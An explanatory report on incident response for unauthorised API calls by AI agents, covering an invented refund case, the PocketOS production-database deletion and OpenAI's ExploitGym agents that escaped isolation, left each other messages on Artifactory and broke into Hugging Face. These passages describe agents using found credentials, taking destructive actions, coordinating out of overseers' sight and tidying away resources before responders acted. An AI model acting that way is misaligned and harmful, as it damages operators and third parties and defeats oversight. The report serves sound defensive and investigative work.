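# Recovering from an unauthorised API call by an AI agent: incident response and root-cause analysis

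## How an AI agent comes to make an API call, and what incident response is

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and lets act through tools. The model itself only reads and writes text, so it relies on the software to look up an order, change a file or send money. To do these things, the software usually has to call an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one computer system accepts from another. When an AI support agent refunds a customer, the software sends a request to a payment system's API with a credential, a key or token that identifies the sender, and the payment system moves the money.

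An agent occasionally makes a call without approval from the people entitled to give it. Such a call is unauthorised even if the API accepted the agent's credential. The people who run the agent then have to stop it, undo what they can and work out why the call happened. Security teams have an established practice for this work, called incident response, though they developed it mostly for human attackers.

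### The path of one call

Most calls involve four parties. A model developer trains the language model and usually runs it on its own servers. An agent vendor builds the scaffold, the software that assembles the model's prompts, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The operator is the organisation that puts the agent to work, and the API provider runs the system that acts on the call. One company can have several of these roles. For example, a retailer that writes its own scaffold is both vendor and operator. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), published by an industry coalition under the standards body OASIS, uses two broader groups, providers and consumers. Providers are model developers, agent developers and API hosts, and they are responsible for the model's robustness, the servers it runs on and the standard guardrails. Consumers are application developers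 and the organisations that use their products, and they are responsible for prompts, filtering within the application and detecting incidents.

An API call starts with a request from a user, a timer or another program. The scaffold then adds other text to this request: the system instructions, in which the vendor and operator set out the agent's role and rules; a description of each tool and its arguments; earlier messages; and any documents that tools have fetched. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists both the instructions and the scaffold as possible sources of an incident, for instance when the instructions don't describe the agent's role in enough detail.

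The model receives all of this as one long text, including any instructions that state the operator's policy (its rules on what the agent may do). A rule that exists only in those instructions works only as far as the model follows it. If the operator wants a stronger guarantee, software further along the path has to enforce the rule.

The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the software that runs the model draws one, and the process repeats. Many models write out some reasoning first, called a chain of thought. The model then produces either a reply or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. A tool call has no effect outside the model until the scaffold reads it, applies any checks that exist, and runs the tool's code. That code builds the API request, fills in default values for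 whatever the model left out, and attaches the credential.

The API provider's system now checks that the credential is genuine and that the request is within its scope, meaning the actions and resources the credential permits. An ordinary credential check does not test whether anyone wanted this particular refund. If the request passes both checks, the system carries it out and returns a result. The scaffold adds the result to the prompt, and the loop repeats until the model writes a final reply or something stops it.

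The ordered record of such a run is its decision trace. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls it a trajectory and identifies four kinds of information in each step: the agent's reasoning, its proposed action, the concrete action, and the environment's response. The paper notes that runs that resolve issues in a software project often exceed 40 steps, and that the effect of one bad early step may appear only at the end.

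Control over the path lies scattered among the parties, and so do the records.

| Point on the path | Who controls it | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | The user; the operator runs the channel | Chat or ticket log at the operator |
| System instructions | Operator, often on top of the vendor's text | Past versions, if anyone keeps them |
| Model output | Model developer; the operator or vendor chooses the model | Raw output, including the tool call, at the developer or in the scaffold's logs |
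| Scaffold and tool code | Agent vendor, or the operator if it built its own | Log of tool calls and their arguments |
| Credential check | API provider runs the check; the operator usually chose the scope | Authentication log at the API provider |
| API request | API provider | Request log at the API provider |
| Effect | API provider's system | Changed data, such as new payments or missing rows |
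| Result returned to the model | API provider writes it; the scaffold passes it on | Tool result in the decision trace |

Often no single party holds the whole record. An operator may have the chat log and be able to get a list of requests from the API provider, while the model's raw output is stored on a vendor's server and expires on a date the operator did not choose.

### The refund agent

In this invented but realistic case, a customer asks a retailer's support agent to refund one €40 order. The agent's instructions require a supervisor for refunds above €100 in total, so the agent may issue this one by itself. The model writes a call to the refund tool but leaves out the order number, and the tool applies any call without an order number to the whole current batch, which holds 240 orders. Nothing in the scaffold checks the total against the €100 limit, and the agent's key permits any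 refund, so the payment API accepts the request and refunds all 240 orders, €9,600 in all. The 239 refunds that the customer did not ask for, worth €9,560, are unauthorised.

To the payment provider, this looks like a known client using a valid key to request refunds that the key allows. The model's output shows one tool call for one customer. The increase from one order to 240 happened inside the tool.

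Any of four changes would have prevented most or all of the loss: an order number in the call, a tool that rejects calls without one, a software check on the total, or a key with a cap on refunds. These changes involve different parts of the system and possibly different companies, so it is not obvious where the fault lies.

### Incident response

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision of Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definition of an incident from US law. Under that definition, an incident either endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system without lawful authority, or breaks or is about to break a law, a security policy or procedure, or an acceptable use policy. All seven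 of the publication's examples start with an attacker, such as one who floods a service with requests or deploys ransomware. The refund agent case involves no attacker. It fits most easily under the second half of the definition, and then only if the retailer's €100 rule counts as a security or acceptable use policy.

The previous revision, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Incidents were fairly rare at the time, and teams usually dealt with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues replace the cycle with the six Functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response. Improvement continues throughout all six, because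 teams should often share lessons as soon as they find them.

In plain terms there are five jobs, and the refund agent needs every one of them:

- Preparation happens beforehand. The retailer decides who may switch the agent off, keeps logs and backups, and settles in its contracts what each supplier may do in an emergency.
- Detection means that a person or a monitor notices 240 refunds where one was due, and that somebody then declares an incident.
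- Response begins with containment, the steps that stop further harm before anyone knows the cause. It also includes the search for that cause and the notices to people outside.
- Recovery restores what it can. The retailer cannot simply delete €9,560 of payments, so it needs further actions to offset them.
- Learning changes the tool, the rules or the key so that the next missing order number costs nothing.

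Agents strain this scheme in three ways.

The agent may still be acting while the team investigates. An intruder may be too, but the agent also has a queue of the retailer's customers waiting for answers. After the 240 refunds, the agent reads the result and carries on. It might close the ticket, or it might notice the mistake and start charging customers to get the money back, which would be another set of unauthorised calls. Nelson and colleagues advise responders to weigh a quick recovery against the value of watching an attacker for longer. Responders face the same choice with an agent, but watching one that holds an unlimited refund key could get expensive.

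An agent may act differently when given the same prompt again, because the software draws each token from a probability distribution. Huo and colleagues compare this to flaky tests, which pass or fail with no change to the code, and note that developers may be unable to tell a real defect from a chance result of sampling or a condition in the environment. If an agent drops an order number once in fifty requests, ten reruns would all come out clean about 82% of the time, and a hurried team might conclude that the problem had gone away. CoSAI therefore advises keeping the raw output from the original run, since a rerun may not reproduce it.

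The agent's credential is usually valid. Much of security monitoring is designed to detect stolen keys, failed logins and access from unusual places, and the refund agent would trigger none of these alarms. Nelson and colleagues also recommend watching for deviations from expected activity, and 240 refunds after one request would be a deviation. But an alarm would catch it only if somebody had already worked out what normal refund activity looks like and set the alarm accordingly.

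### Guidance written for AI systems and agents

Several bodies have tried to adapt incident response to AI. CoSAI keeps NIST's structure and adds guidance specific to agents. It breaks an agent into ten components, including the model, the executor (roughly the scaffold), the tools and the memory, and lists threats and protections for each. The protections for tools are limits on when the agent may invoke them, access control on the API, and least privilege, meaning no more access than the task requires. To contain an agent, CoSAI advises disabling the tools first, which stops the agent's actions but leaves the model in place. It also gives a sample division of labour: an engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and the legal team gives advice. A retailer that has assigned these roles in advance will lose less time while refunds are going out.

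The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit software security project, defines an AI incident more broadly, as any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to unintended, harmful or risk-elevating outcomes, whether or not there is an attacker. One of its cases is the Air Canada chatbot that made up a policy on bereavement fares, after which a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan) is part of the same effort to extend existing response systems to AI. Among the dangers to a business, it lists losses from automated transactions by agents, much like those in the refund case.

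The CoSAI and OWASP documents describe the retailer's incident well, but the retailer would still have to write most of its own playbook. All six of CoSAI's sample playbooks deal with attacks, such as poisoned training data or instructions planted in an agent's memory. CoSAI's list of incident types includes "Rogue Agentic AI", but its example is an agent that closes a curtain when the user says thanks. The three chapters on specific events in OWASP's guide cover attacks on AI systems, supply chains and model providers.

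In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA directly addressed incidents without an attacker in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the term that a recent executive order prescribes for AI in federal documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the system is the target in a cybersecurity incident. Examples of control incidents include unauthorised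 financial transactions.

The refund agent seems to fit, as long as €9,560 counts as significant. It would not fit if the customer's message had contained hidden text telling the agent to refund everyone, because the agencies treat actions that result from this kind of attack, called prompt injection, as instructed. The agencies wrote for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, so the retailer is not quite their intended reader, though they say the practices may also apply to those who deploy such agents.

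In December 2026, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga took up that gap in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He objects that the practices call for monitoring of the model, the software around it, the host and the network, but leave out the identities and API tokens through which a deployed agent acts. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but he is right about agents like the retailer's. A vendor that hosts the agent also holds the decision trace, so the retailer may wait days for a copy. The payment provider's log is evidence not written by the agent, and the retailer can revoke the key without asking the vendor.

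## What makes an agent's call unauthorised

In the refund case, the payment provider received a valid key and a request that the key allowed. The retailer found 239 refunds that nobody had asked for. The two companies could argue for a long time about whether the call was authorised, because the word covers at least four separate questions:

- Did the credential permit the call?
- Did the user's request cover it?
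- Did the operator's policy allow it?
- Did the owner of the affected system consent?

### How the answers can differ

The table adds four invented cases at the same retailer, which now also gives its agent access to a courier's API.

| Case | Credential | User's request | Operator's policy | Owner's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for €40 back, but the agent's key can only read orders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
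| A customer asks how much a refund would come to, and the agent issues it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A customer asks for a new address after dispatch. The courier accepts such changes, but the retailer forbids them to prevent fraud | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A customer cancels a delivery, and the agent uses a courier login that still works although the courier has ended the contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
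| The agent refunds 240 orders instead of one | Yes | Only for one order | No | No, since the retailer also owns the account |

An investigator can fill in the credential column from a server's settings, but has to fill in the others by reading what people wrote or finding out what they agreed.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could delete. The agent lists them but also deletes a few. The deleted emails are promotions, and she loses nothing she wanted, but the paper argues that the agent still overstepped. This reasoning comes from the law of agency, under which someone who acts for another person must stay within the scope that person granted. Unlike ordinary software, whose limits come from permission settings, an agent gets most of its scope from everyday language, which is often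 ambiguous.

The four answers carry different weight. The operator's policy and the owner's consent set outer limits that a customer's request cannot lift. Within those limits, someone entitled to want the call must have wanted it. That is usually the user, though an operator can also order actions in advance, such as an automatic refund whenever the shop charges a card twice. A request also covers the ordinary steps needed to fulfil it, so a customer who asks for a refund has in effect asked the agent to look up the order. A credential shows what its issuer was willing to make possible, which is often only weak evidence of what the issuer wanted.

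### Errors, planted instructions and misuse

An agent's call can be authorised and still be a mistake. Suppose a customer says her parcel never came, the courier's tracking page shows no delivery, and the agent refunds €40. The next day, the parcel turns up at a neighbour's. The refund was based on wrong information, but it was authorised because the customer asked for it and the retailer's rules allowed it.

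The 239 extra refunds also came from a mistake, but they were still unauthorised. A call is unauthorised if nobody allowed it, whether or not it was made by mistake.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of a feature in its coding agent, lists four causes of dangerous actions by an agent. The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the user's goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. The second is an honest mistake, where the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by assuming that a shared resource is a test one. The third is prompt injection. The fourth is a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice.

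A call caused by prompt injection is unauthorised because the user never asked for it. The team needs to handle it differently from an overeager call, because there is an attacker to look for, the planted text is evidence, and other agents may encounter the same text. The team can usually tell from the decision trace which of the two happened, if they kept the tool results as well as the agent's messages.

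An unauthorised call may have no attacker behind it. Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and built 286 test tasks from them. Each task specified the instruction, what would count as finishing, and which actions lay outside the assignment but were still technically possible. They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent took an action outside its assignment. Because the tasks recreate situations in which agents had already gone wrong, this figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in everyday work, and the comparisons between conditions are more useful. On matched tasks, agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary, non-malicious pressures, against 17.6% under malicious injections. More reasoning hardly changed the overall rate (19.3%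 at low effort, 19.1% at high).

In a case of misuse, the agent does what its user wants, but the user had no right to ask for it. A customer who falsely reports a broken kettle to get €40 has misused the refund agent. *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform* (Waqas, 2026) describes a less clear case from November 2026. An engineer at the cloud host Railway admitted testing AI agents on a competitor, Primcloud, whose founder says the agents looked for customer secrets and scanned its network. No data was lost. If the engineer asked for those searches, the agents stayed within their user's request but lacked Primcloud's consent. If the agents came up with the searches themselves, they may also have gone beyond the request. An investigator would need the engineer's exact prompts to tell which happened.

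### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

Railway was also the API provider in one of the best-documented unauthorised calls so far. The operator was PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident a day later in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

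On Friday 24 April the agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway. It needed an API token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains through Railway's command-line tool. The agent used it to send a single API request with the command volumeDelete and the ID of the volume, which held the production database. Railway's API immediately deleted the volume and PocketOS's backups of it, without requiring confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

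Within ten minutes Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS meanwhile restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories at Stripe (a payment processor), calendar entries and confirmation emails. Some newer clients had no account in the restored database, though Stripe kept billing them.

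Railway restored the data on Sunday. Leib (2026) reports for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that this took less than 30 minutes from when Cooper and Crane got in touch. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that PocketOS has all its data again. He explains that the deletion cascaded to the customer's backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups", whether or not a customer has set up any backups. His explanation suggests that the data was recovered from these, though he doesn't specify which copy his colleagues used.

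Some early reports that remain in public databases are wrong about the date of the deletion and the lasting data loss. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which the AI Incident Database reproduces, dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Crane calls 23 April the day before the incident, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the correct date. The Cybersecurity News report also describes a restoration from only the three-month-old backup, with weeks of rebuilding to come. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". This was a fair description on Saturday but was out of date by Monday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*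 (2026) later described the recovery as apparently complete. The data loss was temporary, but there was still an outage and hours of manual work.

### The disagreement about the token

Crane and Railway agree that the token could delete the production volume but disagree about why. Crane writes that Railway offers no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root", with full administrator rights. He adds that nothing warned him of this when he created the token. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already had narrower tokens. An account token reaches everything in the customer's account, a workspace token reaches one workspace, and a project token reaches one project or a single environment in it. OAuth also lets a user grant specific permissions to an outside application. PocketOS's token had account scope, the widest available. Abdelwahab concedes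 that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

The documents support each of them in part. Railway's *Public API Reference* describes project tokens that work only in one environment, and Abdelwahab says that the right scope existed when PocketOS made its token, so Crane seems to have been wrong to say that every token had full reach. Crane was closer to the truth about operations, since none of the three token types in that reference offers a way to allow domain changes and forbid deletions. When mariocodesforfun, a user of Railway's forum, asked about read-only access, he or she was told that tokens inherit the access of the user who holds them. A careful customer could perhaps have created a user with a weaker role and made the token from that account, but few people would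 think of doing so just to add a web domain.

A narrower token might therefore not have saved the database. A project token for the staging environment would have, because it could not have reached production. But if PocketOS had needed the token for domains in production, even the narrowest token would have worked in the database's environment, and presumably could have deleted volumes there.

Before the incident, customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API. *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volumeDelete now "soft-deletes", which means Railway schedules the deletion and keeps the data until the 48 hours are up. Railway also delays the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab promised to review how customers choose a token's scope, and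 Railway now advises developers to use the narrowest token that does the job. Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, still divides account, workspace and project tokens by what they can reach, with no option to exclude a particular operation.

### The four questions applied to PocketOS

The credential permitted the call. Nobody disputes this.

The user's request did not cover the deletion. PocketOS had given the agent a task in staging, and Crane and Abdelwahab both say that nobody told it to delete a database. The agent's much-quoted "confession" matches their accounts but isn't needed to establish this.

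It's a little harder to say whether the call broke the operator's policy. The most relevant rule in Crane's post forbids destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly requests them (git is a tool that tracks versions of code). He says this is consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule's wording doesn't quite cover it, although its purpose plainly does. I'd be surprised if anyone at PocketOS took the omission as permission.

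Whether the owner consented depends on what the agent affected. PocketOS and its clients owned the data and had not agreed to the call. Railway owned the platform and had in effect agreed to run any request with a valid token, although Cooper's first public reaction was that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".

The call that deleted PocketOS's volume was unauthorised, and it would have been even if the volume had held only test data. The agent had already overstepped once before the deletion, by using a token that PocketOS had created for domains and had not given it for this task. In a similar episode in Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. A monitor that catches this kind of search can raise an alarm before any data is lost.

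### "Clean this up"

No reading of the PocketOS task included deleting a volume, but vague requests are harder to judge. In another example from Anthropic's log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a codebase, which can be on the user's machine or on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a search pattern for the old ones and issued a command to delete them.

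The credential allowed the agent to delete branches on the server, and the user had asked it to delete some branches. But the user may have meant only the local ones, and colleagues may have had a claim to the ones on the server. Anthropic would block the command because the request was vague and the deletion was destructive and irreversible. Its general rule is that anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

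This rule is too strict for actions that are easy to undo. People give vague instructions because they want someone else to work out the details, and an agent that asked about every branch would be slower than doing the job by hand. If the agent archives the wrong branch, the user can restore it and word the next request more carefully. The case for asking is much stronger before a permanent deletion on a shared server, where a question takes a few seconds and a wrong guess could destroy a colleague's work. A sensible test for an investigator is therefore whether the agent's reading was a natural one and, if other readings were possible, how much harm the wrong one could do.

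In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This doesn't prove that asking reduced overstepping, since the more cautious agents may have asked more often.

Operators can also reduce the ambiguity in advance by stating the task's scope in the prompt. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of harmless coding tasks, notes that users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that in tests of this kind, removing an explicit statement of scope from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The review suggests that the agent may be responding to the sentence about scope without working out the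 task's limits for itself. Even if so, the sentence is easy to add, and investigators can compare the call with it after an incident.

### An approval that the agent stretches

Suppose a customer wants €120 back for a faulty kettle. The refund agent asks a supervisor, who approves. An hour later, another customer reports the same fault in a more expensive model, and the agent refunds €130 without asking, reasoning that the supervisor has already approved kettle refunds.

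The key permits the second refund and the customer asked for it, but the retailer's policy requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above €100, and the supervisor approved only one payment to one person. If she had written "approve these until the recall is over", the second refund would have been authorised. Because authorisation depends on the words of the approval and on what she saw when she gave it, a log entry that reads only "approved" is of little use. The entry should include the action, the target, the amount and how long the permission lasts.

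Software can also miss this distinction. In auto mode, Claude Code passes risky actions to a second model, a classifier, which decides whether to allow them in place of the user. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real overeager actions, and it let about nine (17%) through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission to force-push, a command that overwrites shared history. In other misses, it took the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent. The sample is small, but these misses closely resemble the kettle case.

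Anthropic found that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and it warns that people stop paying attention to what they approve. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, it reports that auto mode matched or outperformed human approval in internal and third-party tests. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible for users who approve prompts without reading them. An approval is weaker evidence that the user meant to allow the call if they had already approved dozens of prompts that morning. The call may still count as approved, but the retailer should then examine its approval process as well as its agent.

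### Whether a valid credential is enough

On a simpler view, any call with a valid credential is authorised. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's API has always run the commands that authenticated clients call, and automated deployment scripts depend on this. An API provider cannot see what a customer asked an agent to do, and if it tried to guess, it would sometimes block legitimate work. The customer decides who gets a key and what the key permits, and is therefore better placed to prevent misuse. Cooper made a similar point when he told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had received a token with full permissions.

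This is a good argument about what an API provider has to check, and it may matter when the companies argue over who pays, but it does not show that anyone approved the call. A valid key is evidence of approval when a person has written the script that uses it, because that person chose the commands in advance. An agent chooses its commands while it runs, so the person who issued the key may never have considered the command it sends. In the PocketOS case the key was even weaker evidence, because PocketOS had made it for another purpose and the agent found it in a file.

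If having the key were enough to authorise a call, the retailer would have no unauthorised refunds to report, and its €100 rule would have no force unless it was built into the key. Operators should build such limits into keys wherever they can, but many rules depend on facts that cannot be encoded in a key, such as whether a customer asked for a refund or only asked about one.

Railway still allows a deletion to be started through the API with a valid token, but the customer now has two days to notice if the deletion was unwanted.

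## Stopping the agent without losing the evidence

When a customer notices an unwanted deletion, the agent that made it may still be running. Someone has to stop it before its next call, usually without knowing why it made the first one. This is harder than in most incidents because an agent blocked from one route may try another, and the quickest ways to stop it can erase the record of what it was doing.

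In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's detailed timeline of its response, published in the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), shows what can happen when containment comes late or stops too early.

### The order of containment

Suppose an accountant at the retailer spots the 240 refunds while the agent is still answering customers. The team on call has five things to do, and each can fail if the team does it without the others.

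1. Halt the run and its sub-agents, which are further agents that the first one starts to handle parts of its task. Closing the main session may leave a sub-agent issuing refunds, so the team needs a list of everything the run started. A halt also can't call back requests that the payment provider has already accepted.
2. Block the agent's route to the payment API, by switching off the refund tool or filtering the agent's network traffic. This also stops any sub-agents that the team missed. It fails if the agent can reach the same API another way, for instance through a tool that runs arbitrary commands.
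3. Revoke every credential that the agent held or could have read. Revoking only the credentials meant for the task would have left PocketOS's agent with the token it had found. The most dangerous find is a signing key, the secret with which a system produces valid tokens. Whoever has the key can make new tokens as fast as the team revokes old ones, so the team has to replace the key itself.
4. Freeze scheduled jobs and persistent memory (notes that the agent keeps from one run to the next). The refund agent may have scheduled a retry for two in the morning, or saved a note that a supervisor has approved batch refunds. Tomorrow's run would read that note and could start again with a brand-new key.
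5. Search for the same behaviour in other runs. Other runs may have left out an order number too, so the retailer should check the payment log for earlier calls that produced more than one refund. NIST's current guidance, by Nelson and colleagues, warns that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on systems nobody is watching.

AI Investigations, an online project, puts revoking the agent's access first in a draft playbook from June 2026, under the motto "Cut the hands, not the brain." This order suits a retailer whose agent runs on a vendor's servers, because the retailer can revoke access right away but has to wait for the vendor to halt the agent.

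If the team controls both the agent's run and its key, halting the run first is safer, because an agent that is still running when its key stops working may look for another, as PocketOS's agent did. OpenAI found in training that its models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing. Containment can also backfire with malware. NIST's 2012 guide describes malware that regularly contacts another machine and overwrites or encrypts the disk once a responder unplugs the network. If two people are on call, one can halt the run while the other revokes the key.

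The retailer may not need to close its whole support service. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests limiting an agent to read-only tools instead of disabling all its tools, and requiring approval for high-impact actions. New runs could then still look up where customers' parcels are. Japan's AI Safety Institute points out that operators who can control an AI system but can't see what is wrong with it tend to take excessive countermeasures. If the retailer can't tell which runs are affected, it will probably have to stop them all.

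An operator could also ask the agent to contain its own mistake. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a framework that checks for incidents as the agent works, guides the agent through containment and recovery with its own tools, and then writes rules to block similar incidents. The paper reports success rates above 90% for detection, remediation and prevention of repeats across three types of agent. This could work well for the refund agent, which made an honest mistake and might catch it within seconds. But it requires the agent to cooperate and still have access to its tools, so the operator also needs an external way to stop it.

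An agent that cleans up after itself may also remove evidence. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI deleted computing resources they had created, 26 minutes before responders began to stop the runs.

### What to copy first

Killing an agent's process can destroy the evidence an investigator most needs. The context window, the text that the model works from at each step, often exists only in the scaffold's memory and not in a log, so it disappears when the process ends. Many agents also work inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Deleting the container usually deletes any temporary files and scripts that the agent left there.

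In security incidents on ordinary computers, the most common mistake is to destroy evidence in the rush to limit the damage, according to *Incident Response*, a page of course notes from Portland State University. Switching off a machine wipes its working memory, including the list of running processes, the state of network connections and any encryption keys. The notes recommend isolating the machine, copying the data that would vanish soonest, and only then cleaning up.

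AI Investigations applies the same idea to agents and advises suspending the process. A suspended process stops running but stays in memory, so the team can copy it. The table lists what to copy, in the playbook's order, and adds persistent memory and scheduled jobs.

| What to copy | What could destroy it |
|---|---|
| The live session: context window, unfinished tool calls, list of sub-agents | Killing the scaffold, closing the session, or a scaffold that shortens long conversations |
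| Memory of the running processes | Killing the processes or restarting the machine |
| Temporary files and the state of the container | Deleting or rebuilding the container |
| Persistent memory and scheduled jobs | A reset, or a later run that overwrites them |
| The model's raw output and other logs at the developer or vendor | The supplier's deletion date |
| Records at the API provider | The provider's deletion date |
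| Things the agent left elsewhere, such as files in outside accounts | The agent, the account's owner, or a responder who tidies up too soon |

If a vendor hosts the agent, the retailer can't suspend the process or copy its memory. It should immediately ask the vendor to do both and to stop deleting the relevant logs. The vendor will respond faster if the contract already requires this.

For systems with memory, CoSAI's guidance lists resetting the memory and purging the conversation history as containment measures, but either would destroy evidence. The same table recommends making forensic copies before containment, though a hurried responder working down the list of measures might not reach that recommendation. A team can freeze the memory immediately and delay the purge until it has a copy.

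Responders change the evidence too. If someone at the retailer cancels 30 refunds by hand, an investigator may later mistake the cancellations for the agent's work. NIST's 2012 guide recommends working in pairs, so that one person acts while the other writes down each step and its time. AI Investigations also advises against asking the agent at this stage why it made the call, because the answer would contaminate the record.

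### When harm is too urgent to wait

CoSAI recommends copying evidence before containment, while the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises stopping ongoing harm first. These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because several containment steps destroy no evidence. For example, revoking the refund key at the payment provider leaves the agent's context window and files intact. Suppose the agent refunds another €9,600 batch every minute and a full copy takes five minutes. Copying first could lose €48,000. The team can avoid that loss by revoking the key first, then copy the intact evidence without rushing.

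Stopping the agent conflicts with preserving evidence when the only quick way to stop it destroys some of that evidence. For example, an agent might be deleting customer files on a machine that nobody can isolate, in a process that nobody can suspend. The team should then kill the process and accept that it will know less about the cause, because it would be hard to justify losing more customer files for the sake of a better record.

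There is no reason to hurry if the call is over and the agent is idle. PocketOS's database was deleted in nine seconds, before anyone could have stepped in. Killing the process afterwards wouldn't have restored the data, and suspending it would have prevented further calls just as well.

In its current guidance, NIST warns that delaying containment to watch an intruder is dangerous because the intruder could gain more access or reach other systems. It tells teams to consult their lawyers before doing so. NIST's 2012 guide adds that an organisation that knowingly lets a compromise continue may be liable if the attacker uses its systems against others. There is even less reason to keep an agent running just to watch it, since the operator can often rerun it later with simulated tools.

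### OpenAI's response, May to July 2026

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, in an environment OpenAI had built to isolate them from the internet. Some safeguards had been deliberately switched off. The agents entered production systems at Hugging Face that were serving real users. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

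The first signs, in May, were messages that agents were leaving for one another on Artifactory, a service that supplied their environment with software packages. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the messages and saw that agents had reached the internet without permission.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks machines for services it can connect to. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were also using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

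A week later, on the evening of 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and the service failed. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, they rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the paths the agents had used, and reported the flaw to its developer, JFrog.

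OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

Accounts differ on what happened to the old messages. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk OpenAI gave in August and says the company deleted them after the outage. Both accounts can be true, since a team can keep a copy of the storage and still clear the messages from the live service. OpenAI could later identify the minute on 20 April when agents wrote their first file to the old service, so a good deal of evidence seems to have survived.

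Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

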